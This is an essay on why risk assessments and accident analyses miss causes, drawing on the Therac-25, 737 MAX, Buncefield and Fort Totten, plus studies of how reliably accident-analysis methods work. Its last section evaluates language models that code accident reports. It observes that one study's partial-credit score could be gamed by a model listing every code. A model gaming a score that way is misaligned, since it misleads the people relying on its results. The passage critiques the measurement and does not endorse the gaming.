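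AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a given period, engineers need about three times that period without a failure. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would have supported only a claim of no more than one failure in 900 hours.

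### Overdoses that AECL called impossible

The machine often stopped with messages such as "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. Most of these stops were harmless, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. After a less serious stop, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. An operator involved in one overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. She had heard in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

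In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and indicated that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed "P" repeatedly, which was standard procedure. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a normal treatment. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It improved that part of the design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

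That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns after treatment. AECL answered the hospital's questions with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the burns, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected the machine because of the claimed improvement in safety, so this unsupported figure contributed to their failure to recognize the overdose.

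The fault was discovered in Tyler, Texas, where two men died after receiving overdoses. On March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electrons, and started the treatment. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient was already trying to get off the table, but the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, said an overdose was impossible, and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. After checks found no electrical problem, the hospital resumed using the machine on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received an overdose.

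The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. It appeared only when they edited the prescription quickly. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change made during that time. When it did, the software could put the turntable in the position for electrons while keeping the much stronger beam for X-rays. The dose was so high that it saturated the instruments measuring it, and they gave a low reading.

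This could happen without any component breaking. The probability depended on how fast the operator typed, which increased with experience. AECL's analysts could not have represented this as a random hardware failure, however carefully they estimated the rate.

A second software fault contributed to another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. The next month, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart asked AECL to tell customers to stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL eventually added protection that did not depend on the software. A new safety analysis could not establish high confidence in the code that selected the beam's energy. The 1983 analysis had assigned that function the figure of 10⁻¹¹.

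### Five recurring gaps

The Therac-25 assessments had gaps that also appear in other cases:

- Analysts assume that operators will respond correctly and in time. AECL left operators to decide whether to continue after a fault but gave them a false dose reading. Airbus likewise relied on pilots when it classed the loss of speed readings as only "major".
- They treat failures as independent when the same cause can produce several. At Buncefield, for example, one contractor maintained both protective layers.
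- They treat software as correct, as AECL did when it excluded programming errors.
- They do not use known anomalies to correct the estimate. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL's new calculation made the machine look safer. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's fleet estimate still assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope with MCAS.
- They leave organizations out of the model. AECL had no effective procedure for following up reports of injuries, and its fault tree did not cover this.

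Analysts often leave these things out because they are hard to quantify. They can reasonably do so when comparing two switches, since a hardware model can show which one is more reliable, but applying the result to the whole machine is misleading. If a software error causes an overdose in one treatment in 10,000, making a switch 100,000 times more reliable has almost no effect on the patient's risk.

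AECL would also have had to take outside warnings seriously to update its risk estimate as anomalies appeared. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked it to require a full reset after dose-rate faults and to add an independent check of the turntable's position. AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. Both Tyler patients received their overdoses after this request.

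### When a fault also confuses the operator

The first two gaps can combine. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 1,000, and pilots respond wrongly to one problem in 100. If these failures are independent, both happen on one flight in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01). But the false reading may also set off several contradictory warnings. If half of the pilots then respond wrongly, both failures happen on one flight in 2,000 (0.001 × 0.5), which is 50 times as often, even though the sensor is just as reliable.

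The error can be large even if most sensor faults are easy to recognize. If only one fault in ten is confusing enough to mislead half of the pilots, the risk is about six times the original estimate.

Even good records of pilots' everyday performance would not reveal this mistake. If pilots deal with 1,000 ordinary problems for every confusing sensor fault, their overall failure rate is about 1.05%, close to the assumed 1%. The analyst has to find out how pilots respond to the sensor fault itself, with all the warnings it triggers. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out those warnings.

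In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) argues that the way regulators reason about redundancy, the use of duplicate or backup parts, leads them to predict imperfectly how much it helps in practice. The A330 has three speed probes, for example, but ice can block them all at once.

### Safety work that cannot reveal a problem

A bad risk assessment can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for problems. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term probative blindness for safety work that gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". For example, AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement reassured the hospital in Yakima, even though AECL had not established what was wrong.

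Rae and Alexander searched official accounts of four cases for safety work that should have been able to change people's beliefs about safety but had not. They excluded checks that nobody had carried out and those that had raised concern but led to no action. They also excluded work that nobody expected to reveal a hazard or that had nothing to do with the accident.

One case was the lithium-ion battery on the Boeing 787. In November 2006 its manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through a battery cell to create a short circuit. From this single documented test, the company concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells or start a fire. The aircraft's safety assessment then put the likelihood of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed in January 2013, within the first 52,000 flight hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance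 of even one such failure in that time would have been less than about one in 190,000.

GS Yuasa also scanned every battery for manufacturing defects. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show the debris and wrinkles the company was looking for. Boeing and the FAA reviewed the safety analysis without finding the problem.

People can also explain away a test that reveals danger. On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010, pressure rose during tests of the well's cement barrier, a sign that the barrier was leaking. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", in which outside pressure squeezed the drill pipe, and accepted the result of a test on another pipe instead. The well blew out, killing 11 people.

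Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, a NASA report gave a 99% probability that no foam would break off from a particular area of the fuel tank. The report omitted several known foam losses and counted flights without records as flights without losses. A later review put the chance of losing foam at about 10%.

A risk assessment made the Australian government less aware of a hazard it had already heard about. In February 2009, industry representatives told officials running a home insulation program about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants, but the final risk register left out training and workplace safety. Four installers died within a year of the meeting, two of them electrocuted when they used metal staples with foil insulation.

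These examples are persuasive individually but give little indication of how common probative blindness is, because Rae and Alexander chose cases that had already gone wrong. They also accepted the causes given in the official reports. Probative blindness is harder to recognize before something goes wrong, because a sound inspection of a safe machine also changes nobody's mind. An organization can sometimes check a test by trying it on a known defect. GS Yuasa, for example, could have scanned a battery that it knew contained debris. A fault tree is harder to check this way, because its most dangerous omissions may be things nobody has imagined.

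### Failures beyond any test

Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that even the most rigorous assessments can contain undetectable errors, because engineering tests and models have inherent limits. His example is Boeing's testing of the 737 before the Aloha Airlines fuselage failure of 1988. Boeing had pressurized and depressurized part of a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended life, without producing major cracks. But that fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in salty air, and flaws in its bonding had let salt water seep between the metal sheets. To cover every combination of age, climate and manufacturing flaw, Boeing would have had to test hundreds of aircraft for decades.

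The problem grows with the reliability required. Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that a system meant to fail only once in 10,000 hours must withstand conditions that arise about that often. To reduce the rate to once in 100,000 hours, engineers have to anticipate conditions that are ten times rarer. The critical systems of modern airliners fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of thumb above, demonstrating this would take about three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

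Downer thinks manufacturers achieved this reliability by studying failures for decades and changing their designs slowly, so each new airliner resembled older ones whose faults engineers already understood. This convincingly explains why flying is so safe, and it is a good reason to distrust a similar reliability figure for an entirely new kind of machine. But the approach depends on judging correctly which changes are small, and the FAA misjudged this with the 737 MAX.

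A manufacturer could misuse Downer's argument to excuse almost any accident. Testing could have found the Therac-25's fault, since Hager reproduced it by typing quickly. The Therac-20 had the same programming error, which tripped breakers and blew fuses at the University of Chicago whenever new students practiced on the machine. The Therac-20's hardware kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance there. Downer himself attributes the 737 MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings.

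### How risk analysts have responded

Risk analysts have tried to include people in their models through human reliability analysis. They break a task into steps, estimate how often people get each step wrong, and adjust the estimates for conditions such as stress, time pressure or poor displays. A handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983 also includes a rule for dependence between errors. When one error makes another much more likely, analysts raise the second probability halfway to certainty, so 1 in 100 becomes (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or about 50%. This adjustment is almost the same as the one in the pilot example, so analysts have had the mathematics for a long time. But they still have to notice the link, and the handbook's rule was for links between human actions, not between a faulty sensor and a confused pilot.

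The International HRA Empirical Study tested several of these methods at a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews dealt with simulated emergencies, and teams of analysts predicted how well the crews would do. In a simple steam generator leak, one crew took too long to isolate the damaged generator. When the instruments that normally identify the leak had also failed, half of the crews took too long. The analysts were fairly good at identifying difficult tasks, but their estimates of the probability of failure varied widely. A later American study found considerable differences even between teams using the same method. The methods therefore seem more useful for finding weak points than for producing a precise failure rate.

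Other models add organizational factors. At a chemical plant that is short-staffed on three shifts in ten, operators might miss one alarm in ten on those shifts and one in 100 on the others. Late maintenance might also leave a sensor faulty on one short-staffed shift in 200 and on one in 1,000 of the other shifts. Both failures would then occur together on about one shift in 6,400. Multiplying the average failure rates would give about one in 12,300, because this ignores how short-staffing makes both failures more likely at once.

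In 1990 Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck applied this approach to the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. They estimated that about 15% of the tiles accounted for roughly 85% of the risk, and linked mistakes in tile maintenance to management problems such as time pressure. NASA could use such a ranking to decide where to inspect first, even if the absolute figures were wrong. The organizational part of these models is much harder to validate because researchers cannot run the same plant many times under good and bad management. They often rely on experts to judge how strongly management affects each failure rate.

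Precursor programs analyze events that have happened. A precursor here is usually an event that could form part of an accident, such as the failure of a safety system, whereas Rozzi's organizational precursors are background conditions. When such events occur, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate how likely a severe accident was, given what had already gone wrong.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains how these data can test a risk model. If the model wrongly treats two failures as independent, they will occur together more often than it predicts. In the pilot example, an analyst would expect about two wrong responses in 200 sensor faults. If the records contained 100, the assumption would clearly be wrong, and the analyst might discover this before anyone died.

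An early precursor study cast doubt on nuclear risk models. In 1982 Minarick and Kukielka used incidents from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that severe core damage would occur about once in 200 to 600 years of reactor operation, compared with about once in 20,000 years in the regulator's 1975 safety study. Industry reviewers considered the 1982 rate far too high, and it depended heavily on a few events, including the Three Mile Island accident. But even a tenth of that rate would have been well above the 1975 figure.

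Precursor programs also must decide which events to analyze. The National Academy of Engineering warns that a high threshold can exclude hazards nobody anticipated, but that setting it too low can overwhelm staff with false alarms. It therefore suggests that even programs with a high threshold should accept reports of serious events that fit no existing category.

For the Therac-25, no statistical method could have made up for the missing reports of injuries and malfunctions. American hospitals did not have to report injuries from medical devices to the manufacturer or the FDA until Congress changed the law in 1990. A government study cited by Leveson and Turner found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

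### The FAA's 2024 rule

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, addresses some of these gaps in the design of large airplanes. Its main change concerns latent failures, a term that Reason used for management decisions but that here means equipment faults that nobody detects when they occur. The disabled switch at Buncefield was such a fault.

The traditional standard requires a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours, averaged over all aircraft. This average can hide a much higher risk on particular aircraft. Suppose one aircraft in a million has an undetected fault, and a second failure, with a probability of one in 1,000 per hour, would then cause a crash. The average risk is one in a billion per hour, but the people on the faulty aircraft face a risk of one in 1,000 per hour.

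Manufacturers must now eliminate such combinations where practical. Where they cannot, the probability of the second failure must be no more than about one in 100,000 per hour, and the probability that the hidden fault is present must be no more than one in 1,000. Inspections needed to find hidden faults become mandatory limits in the aircraft's maintenance instructions.

The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. The accompanying guidance treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This is a better safeguard than a very low probability estimate like AECL's, because it still works when the estimate is wrong. But it might not have stopped Boeing from using a single sensor for MCAS. Boeing had classed an unintended activation as "major", so the ban would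 not have applied unless somebody had challenged the company's assumption about pilots.

The FAA's changes on crew response are weaker. The old rule required safety assessments to consider the warnings a crew would get and the corrective action it would have to take. The FAA moved this requirement into guidance, which is more detailed than the old rule but leaves manufacturers freer to use other methods. The agency argued that a rule should set goals and leave methods to guidance, and that the old list was incomplete. The rule still requires manufacturers to give crews timely information about unsafe conditions and to design controls and displays that minimize mistakes.

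The part of the guidance on assumptions may prove more important. In 2014, the year it reported on the 787 battery fire, the NTSB asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions and data behind safety assessments of new technology, and the FAA says the new guidance covers this. If FAA engineers apply it to assumptions about pilots, they could challenge an assumed four-second response time before an aircraft enters service. The FAA also links the guidance to the certification law that Congress passed after the 737 MAX crashes.

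The calculation excludes software errors because the guidance does not count errors as failures. Aviation regulators instead expect developers to follow stricter procedures for more critical software. This approach avoids inventing a probability like AECL's, but it offers less protection when software correctly implements a dangerous specification, as MCAS did.

The FAA dealt with organizations in a separate rule, *Safety Management Systems* (April 2024), which requires more companies, including charter airlines and air tour operators, to have a formal system for managing safety. Such a system could report known anomalies to the engineers who made the original estimates. It could also produce paperwork that reassures managers without revealing anything, as the workshops in Australia did.

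The system safety rule will probably change manufacturers' work only modestly. The FAA expected it to cost them little or nothing, because they already had to meet very similar European requirements and much of the rest was standard practice. It applies to new designs and to significant changes to existing ones, so manufacturers do not have to reassess aircraft already in service.

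## How far accident analysis can be trusted to find organizational causes

Much of the evidence about gaps in risk assessments comes from accident analysis, in which investigators or researchers reconstruct causes from records, interviews and data. Two careful analysts can study the same records and criticize different organizations, partly because their methods lead them to ask different questions.

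### Four methods

AcciMap, the Rasmussen-based method that Read and colleagues applied to aviation reports, arranges causes by level and links them with arrows. As Stanton, Salmon and colleagues explain in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, the analyst first lists everyone who shared responsibility for safety, then records what each did or failed to do. Because AcciMap has no list of permitted causes, it can be used in any industry, but the result depends heavily on the analyst's judgment.

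Leveson's CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller can be a person, a department, a regulator or a computer program. The analyst diagrams who was supposed to control what, with instructions going down and information coming back up. For each controller, the analyst asks which control failed, what assumptions the controller was acting on, and why the action made sense given those assumptions.

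Analysts use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to assign each failure in an accident report to a category from a fixed list based on Reason's ideas. The categories are grouped into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that encouraged them, poor supervision, and organizational influences. Because analysts use the same list, researchers can count causes across hundreds of accidents. The standard version has no level for regulators or government, although some analysts have added one.

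Researchers who code letters and interviews usually start without a fixed list of categories. They label relevant passages and then group the labels, as Macrae did with the Uber documents. Rozzi used this method to find that the FAA and the NTSB disagreed about the purpose of the low-altitude warning, which no HFACS category would have suggested. The categories depend on the coder, so a second coder is a valuable check.

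### One collision, two answers

The Fort Totten collision shows how the choice between AcciMap and CAST can change an analyst's conclusions. An AcciMap would put the faulty track circuit at the bottom and, above it, the two crews who left the circuit in service. Above the crews, it would show the managers who never saw the work order, the board that did not question the general manager, and the oversight committee that could not compel WMATA to act. The diagram would make it hard to blame the crews alone. But it would give no reason to consider one cause more important than another, and a reader might well conclude that Metrorail mainly needed a stronger overseer.

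An analyst using CAST would start from the rule that the control system must never treat an occupied block as vacant. WMATA's engineers had tried to enforce this rule with their middle-shunt test, but nobody told them whether technicians were using it, so they had little reason to think the danger remained. The second crew followed the old instruction, and the result gave them reason to think the block was safe. This analysis points to missing feedback between two departments, which WMATA could have corrected without a new law.

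The two answers are compatible, but they would lead an official with a limited budget to different reforms. An analyst using HFACS would probably classify the case under supervision, as a failure to correct a known problem, and leave out the oversight committee.

Stanton and colleagues made a similar comparison by applying eight methods to the Uber crash. Their AcciMap contained 39 decisions, actions and events, including the lack of national and international standards for testing automated cars. Their HFACS table included no factors above the company level. A third method, which plots events on a timeline, had no place for management or regulators.

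One comparison of accident analysis methods recommended AcciMap for investigating road crashes. However, one set of its criteria came from Rasmussen's theory of accidents, which favored AcciMap because it is based on that theory, and the researchers rated the practicality of each method themselves. They also acknowledged that there was little evidence on whether different analysts would get the same results with most of these methods.

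### Do analysts agree?

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports a study in which thirty safety professionals and researchers learned AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, then used each for an hour to analyze the Uber crash. They repeated the exercise four weeks later. Participants received the causes in advance. With AcciMap, they had to place 37 causes at the right level and draw the links between them. With CAST, they had to match 17 causes to controls and classify each failure.

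The table shows how many of the answers in one analysis also appeared in another. The comparison between people covers ten of the more experienced participants.

| Task | Same person, four weeks apart (mean) | Different people (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: placing causes at a level | 76% | 57% |
| AcciMap: linking causes | 36% | 27% |
| CAST: matching causes to controls | 66% | 61% |
| CAST: classifying the failures | 43% | 56% |

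None of these figures reaches the 80% that the researchers considered acceptable. The low agreement on AcciMap's links matters most for organizational explanations. Analysts can fairly easily agree that a budget decision belongs at the management level, but the explanation depends on the arrow from that decision to what the operator did. When participants repeated the analysis a month later, most did not draw the same arrows.

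Across both tasks, different people agreed on 57% of answers with CAST and 42% with AcciMap. Some of CAST's advantage may come from the exercise, since participants using CAST received a finished control diagram and had fewer than half as many causes to sort. Real investigators have months to work and can argue with colleagues, which should improve agreement, but they also have to find the causes themselves.

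When analysts do have to find the causes, their choice of method can greatly affect which ones they find. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. According to the 2023 study's summary, the causes they found overlapped by 65% between analysts who used CAST and by 38% between those who used AcciMap. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%.

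Practitioners' analyses also agree only partly with those of experts. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021) found a weak to moderate correlation between the two for the methods AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes a health care study, reported by Igene, Johnson and Long in 2022, in which three teams used AcciMap independently. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They identified causes close to the physical work more consistently than causes at the organizational level. Three teams are too few to confirm this difference, but it is plausible because a physical failure leaves evidence that a management decision often does not.

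Analysts can disagree without being wrong. An accident like Buncefield has dozens of contributing causes, and two people with an hour each could pick different ones that were all real. Combining their lists would then give a fuller account, but it would also combine any mistakes, and a reader could not tell the real causes from the mistaken ones. An organizational cause is therefore more convincing if a document or a physical test supports it than if it appears only on one analyst's diagram.

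### Hindsight applies to managers too

In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue that people who know how a decision turned out cannot fairly judge how well it was made. They open with a parable about an operator who types the wrong number and blows up a machine. Most people blame the operator, until some "enlightened people" blame the managers and designers instead. The managers reply that they did not know what would happen and had deadlines and budgets to meet. A voice in the crowd points out that their critics have the benefit of hindsight, and the enlightened people have no good answer.

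Blaming managers instead of pilots does not remove hindsight bias. It may make the bias worse, because managers make many more decisions in the years before an accident than pilots make in the last few minutes, and an analyst can search all of the managers' decisions for a mistake.

Analysts can reduce hindsight bias by asking what each person knew at the time, as CAST requires, and by relying on documents from before the accident. But they already know the outcome when they choose which documents to read. The few reports Boeing received of the landing mode coming on early look ominous when read together, but they arrived among a vast number of others.

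A stronger test is whether anyone recognized the danger before the accident. WMATA's engineers and Buncefield's staff recognized it years earlier, so hindsight cannot explain their concern. Hindsight could still lead an analyst to underestimate how many other alarming reports reached the same managers and were not followed by an accident.

### Organizations that had no accident

Investigators study the organization that had the accident and seldom look at others with the same weaknesses. Suppose ten of 1,000 fuel depots have an overflow, and eight of those ten kept poor records of faults. Investigators who examined only those ten could not tell whether overflows were more common at depots with poor records, because that depends on how many of the other depots kept poor records too. If 800 of the 1,000 depots kept poor records, the overflow rate was 1% among them (8 in 800) and 1% among the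 rest (2 in 200). If only 200 did, the rates were 4% (8 in 200) and 0.25% (2 in 800), a sixteenfold difference.

This objection is serious for any claim that a condition generally causes accidents, but weaker for a claim about one accident, where the mechanism can often be traced. At Fort Totten, investigators found that the block failed to detect a shunt in the middle. They did not need to survey other railways to conclude that a proper test would have revealed the fault. "Poor safety culture" has no such mechanism to test, so the missing comparison weakens that explanation much more.

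### Where investigators stop

Every cause has earlier causes, so investigators have to stop somewhere. In *Accident investigation*, Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012) think most stop too soon. They argue that standard methods look back only a few steps before the first active failure, whereas the best inquiries reconstruct a long decline. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* went back about 22 years, to the first shuttle launch, and examined decisions by the White House and Congress.

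Dien and colleagues also describe a survey of 49 organizations in 15 European countries. In 2001, 69% had an internal procedure for investigating accidents, but only 20% recommended a specific method, and none mentioned a method for analyzing organizations. The problem seems to have persisted. In *Exploring the potential of Safety Management Systems to support New Approaches*, Accou (2023) finds that investigators usually look only at immediate causes and hardly ever analyze weaknesses in how a company manages safety.

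Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, criticizes methods that require a direct technical link between each cause and the accident, because they tend to make individuals look culpable. An analyst using such a method can link a pilot's control inputs to a crash, but not a training budget. An agency's legal mandate, its staff's expertise and its dealings with the companies involved also affect what an investigation finds, as the dispute over the Turkish Airlines report suggests. Dien and colleagues stress that analysts are not neutral, and that their position and interests can influence their findings.

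The NTSB's Fort Totten report examined WMATA's board, its overseers and the limits of federal law. Dien and colleagues, writing two years later, therefore overstate their case when they claim that national agencies such as the NTSB still concentrate on technical failures and front-line staff. Tracing causes to higher levels is not always more useful, however. Almost any American transport accident can be linked to a decision by Congress, but a recommendation to Congress may be less useful than adding a box to a test form. It is sensible for investigators to stop at the last organization that could have acted on the information it had, and to state this rule in their report.

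Accou proposes a more systematic way to trace an accident to its organizational causes. Investigators start close to the accident, with a departure from expected performance, and examine how the organization was supposed to monitor and control it. They then repeat these steps for the management process above. Accou tried the method with working investigators, who liked the familiar steps. The method still requires investigators to establish the sequence of events first.

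### Finding what the categories contain

A method's categories can also shape its findings. In *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, Kaci and Sharma (2026) coded 569 decisions from reports on 30 ships that ran aground. They used four headings guided by Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which represents an accident as a path through holes in several layers of defense. They then used statistical analysis to find which codes tended to occur together. One group combined lone watchkeeping with missed decisions and overreliance on automation, and another combined overload with delay and poor communication.

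These are useful descriptions of how groundings unfold. Kaci and Sharma also present them as empirical support for the Swiss cheese model, but they had used that model to choose the codes. The four headings were communication, decision-making, use of information, and human factors such as fatigue. None of them covered shipowners or regulators, so the analysis could hardly have found that either was important. The sample also included only ships that had run aground, and some ships that avoided grounding may also have had a tired officer alone on watch.

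Fixed categories let researchers compare hundreds of accidents, which they could not do if each analyst invented new terms. Researchers can guard against circular results by recording every cause that fits no category and by checking whether a different set of categories would produce the same pattern.

### What the reports leave out

No method can recover a cause that the source documents omit. Stanton and colleagues applied their methods properly to the Uber crash, but they had only the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage. In their AcciMap analysis, they wrote that the car identified the pedestrian at the third attempt. The NTSB's final report showed that the software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. From their CAST analysis, they concluded that the failures mainly concerned control, not feedback. The final report showed that Uber had a camera pointed at each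 operator and rarely checked the recordings, which is a clear failure of feedback.

Operators' reports are also incomplete. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) summarizes an FAA team's 1996 review of accident, incident and confidential reports. Incorrect settings appeared in 28% of the reports, but pilots' confusion about the automation's mode appeared in only 6%. The team suggested the 6% figure might be low because people find it difficult to report something they were unaware of. The same difficulty must apply to organizational causes, since pilots rarely know what the manufacturer assumed about them.

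### Better evidence

Some research designs avoid several of these problems. Comparing a success with a failure, as Rozzi did with Alphasky and Deltasky, at least shows whether the successful organization had the same weaknesses. The comparison would be stronger if researchers chose organizations of similar size and recorded their practices before knowing which would succeed.

Near-miss data can supply the comparison with safe outcomes that accident reports lack. The BEA compared Air France 447 with 13 other flights whose crews lost their speed readings and landed safely, which allowed it to separate what was common on such flights from what was unusual about the accident.

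Studies of normal work include days when nothing goes wrong, so they can show what was different when something did. *A very temporary operating instruction* examines how two aircraft came too close together after a go-around, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. Heathrow had 735 go-arounds in 2018, about two a day, and controllers have practiced ways of handling them. An investigator who looked only at this event might miss that and treat the go-around as an emergency that overwhelmed the controllers. The explanation has to include the unusual combination of storms, heavy workload and standard procedures that did not suit the conditions.

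These designs are slower and more expensive than reading accident reports, and companies may not let researchers in. Records made before an accident are often the best substitute, especially if analysts also count similar warnings that were not followed by an accident.

### Lessons lost

Even a correct analysis may change very little. In 1980 the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry published a list of problems with cockpit automation that included responses to false alarms, failure to heed real ones, and loss of skill. Gawron's table of later accidents and incidents contains many examples of such problems, and some of the events closely resemble each other:

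- In 1988 an Airbus A320 nearly landed three miles short of Gatwick because it was in a mode that controlled its rate of descent, although the crew had programmed a three-degree path. In 1990 a pilot near San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees. In 1992 an A320 crashed near Strasbourg, and the evidence suggests that its crew had selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees.
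- In 1991 the pilots of an Airbus A310 at Moscow pushed the nose down while the autopilot, in go-around mode, was trimming it up. They regained control after several extreme swings. In 1994 the crew of an A300 at Nagoya got into a similar struggle with the autopilot, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

The table makes learning look worse than it is because it can't list the accidents that earlier lessons prevented. Someone searching a long table for similar events will also find some by chance. But the A320 crews made nearly the same mistake, so coincidence is a poor explanation, and the first two events were warnings in which nobody died.

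Woods and colleagues complained in 1994 that 15 years of research on human error had made "remarkably little impact" on industry and regulators. They noted that companies have invested heavily in their systems and cannot easily change them just because a researcher finds a flaw. In their parable, managers ask how anyone knows that the proposed fixes are worth their enormous cost, and the enlightened people hesitate again.

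The cases in which somebody understood the fault cast doubt on Dien and colleagues' suspicion that the same errors recur mainly because companies analyze them badly. WMATA's engineers already had an effective test, but their bulletin did not reach the technicians, and a better method of analysis would not have changed that.

### Coding reports with language models

Researchers have begun using large language models to code accident reports. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to assign HFACS codes to NTSB accounts of accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. During training, the model wrote six answers for each account, and the training program reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

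The model chose exactly the right set of codes for 18% of about 100 test accounts, up from 4%. On a looser measure that gave partial credit, it scored 88%. It beat the larger GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on key measures.

The 18% figure understates how well the model judged individual codes. There were ten possible codes, and a model that judged each one correctly 84% of the time would get all ten right in only about 18% of accounts (0.84^10). The 88% figure may overstate the model's accuracy. During training, the partial score did not fall when the model added wrong codes to the right ones, so listing all ten would have earned the maximum partial score. If the test measure had the same flaw, the 88% would be weak evidence of accuracy.

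The study does not test whether a model can find organizational causes, because Ahmadi and colleagues used only the two lower levels of HFACS. They left out supervision and organizational influences, arguing that these rarely matter in private flying. That is reasonable when the pilot owns the aircraft, but a model trained this way would be useless in a case like WMATA or Boeing.

*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) compared six models' coding of fatal road crashes with the coding in an official database. The models worked from police narratives, while the human coders had used the full crash report. When a model and the database disagreed, either could have been wrong, or the two might have been using different definitions. The researchers therefore reported agreement rather than accuracy. They also counted how often each model declined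 to assign a code. Declining is useful because a model that always answers may supply a cause that the narrative does not support.

Newer models would probably match human coders more closely, but better coding of finished reports would mostly reproduce what investigators had already decided to include. Researchers could learn more by using models to analyze the records that investigators have no time to read, such as every maintenance log and crew report from many airlines, including airlines that had no accident. They would have to guard against hindsight here too. If a model's training data covered the Amsterdam crash, it would already include information about which altimeter reports turned out to matter, so a fair test would have to use faults whose outcome nobody knows yet.
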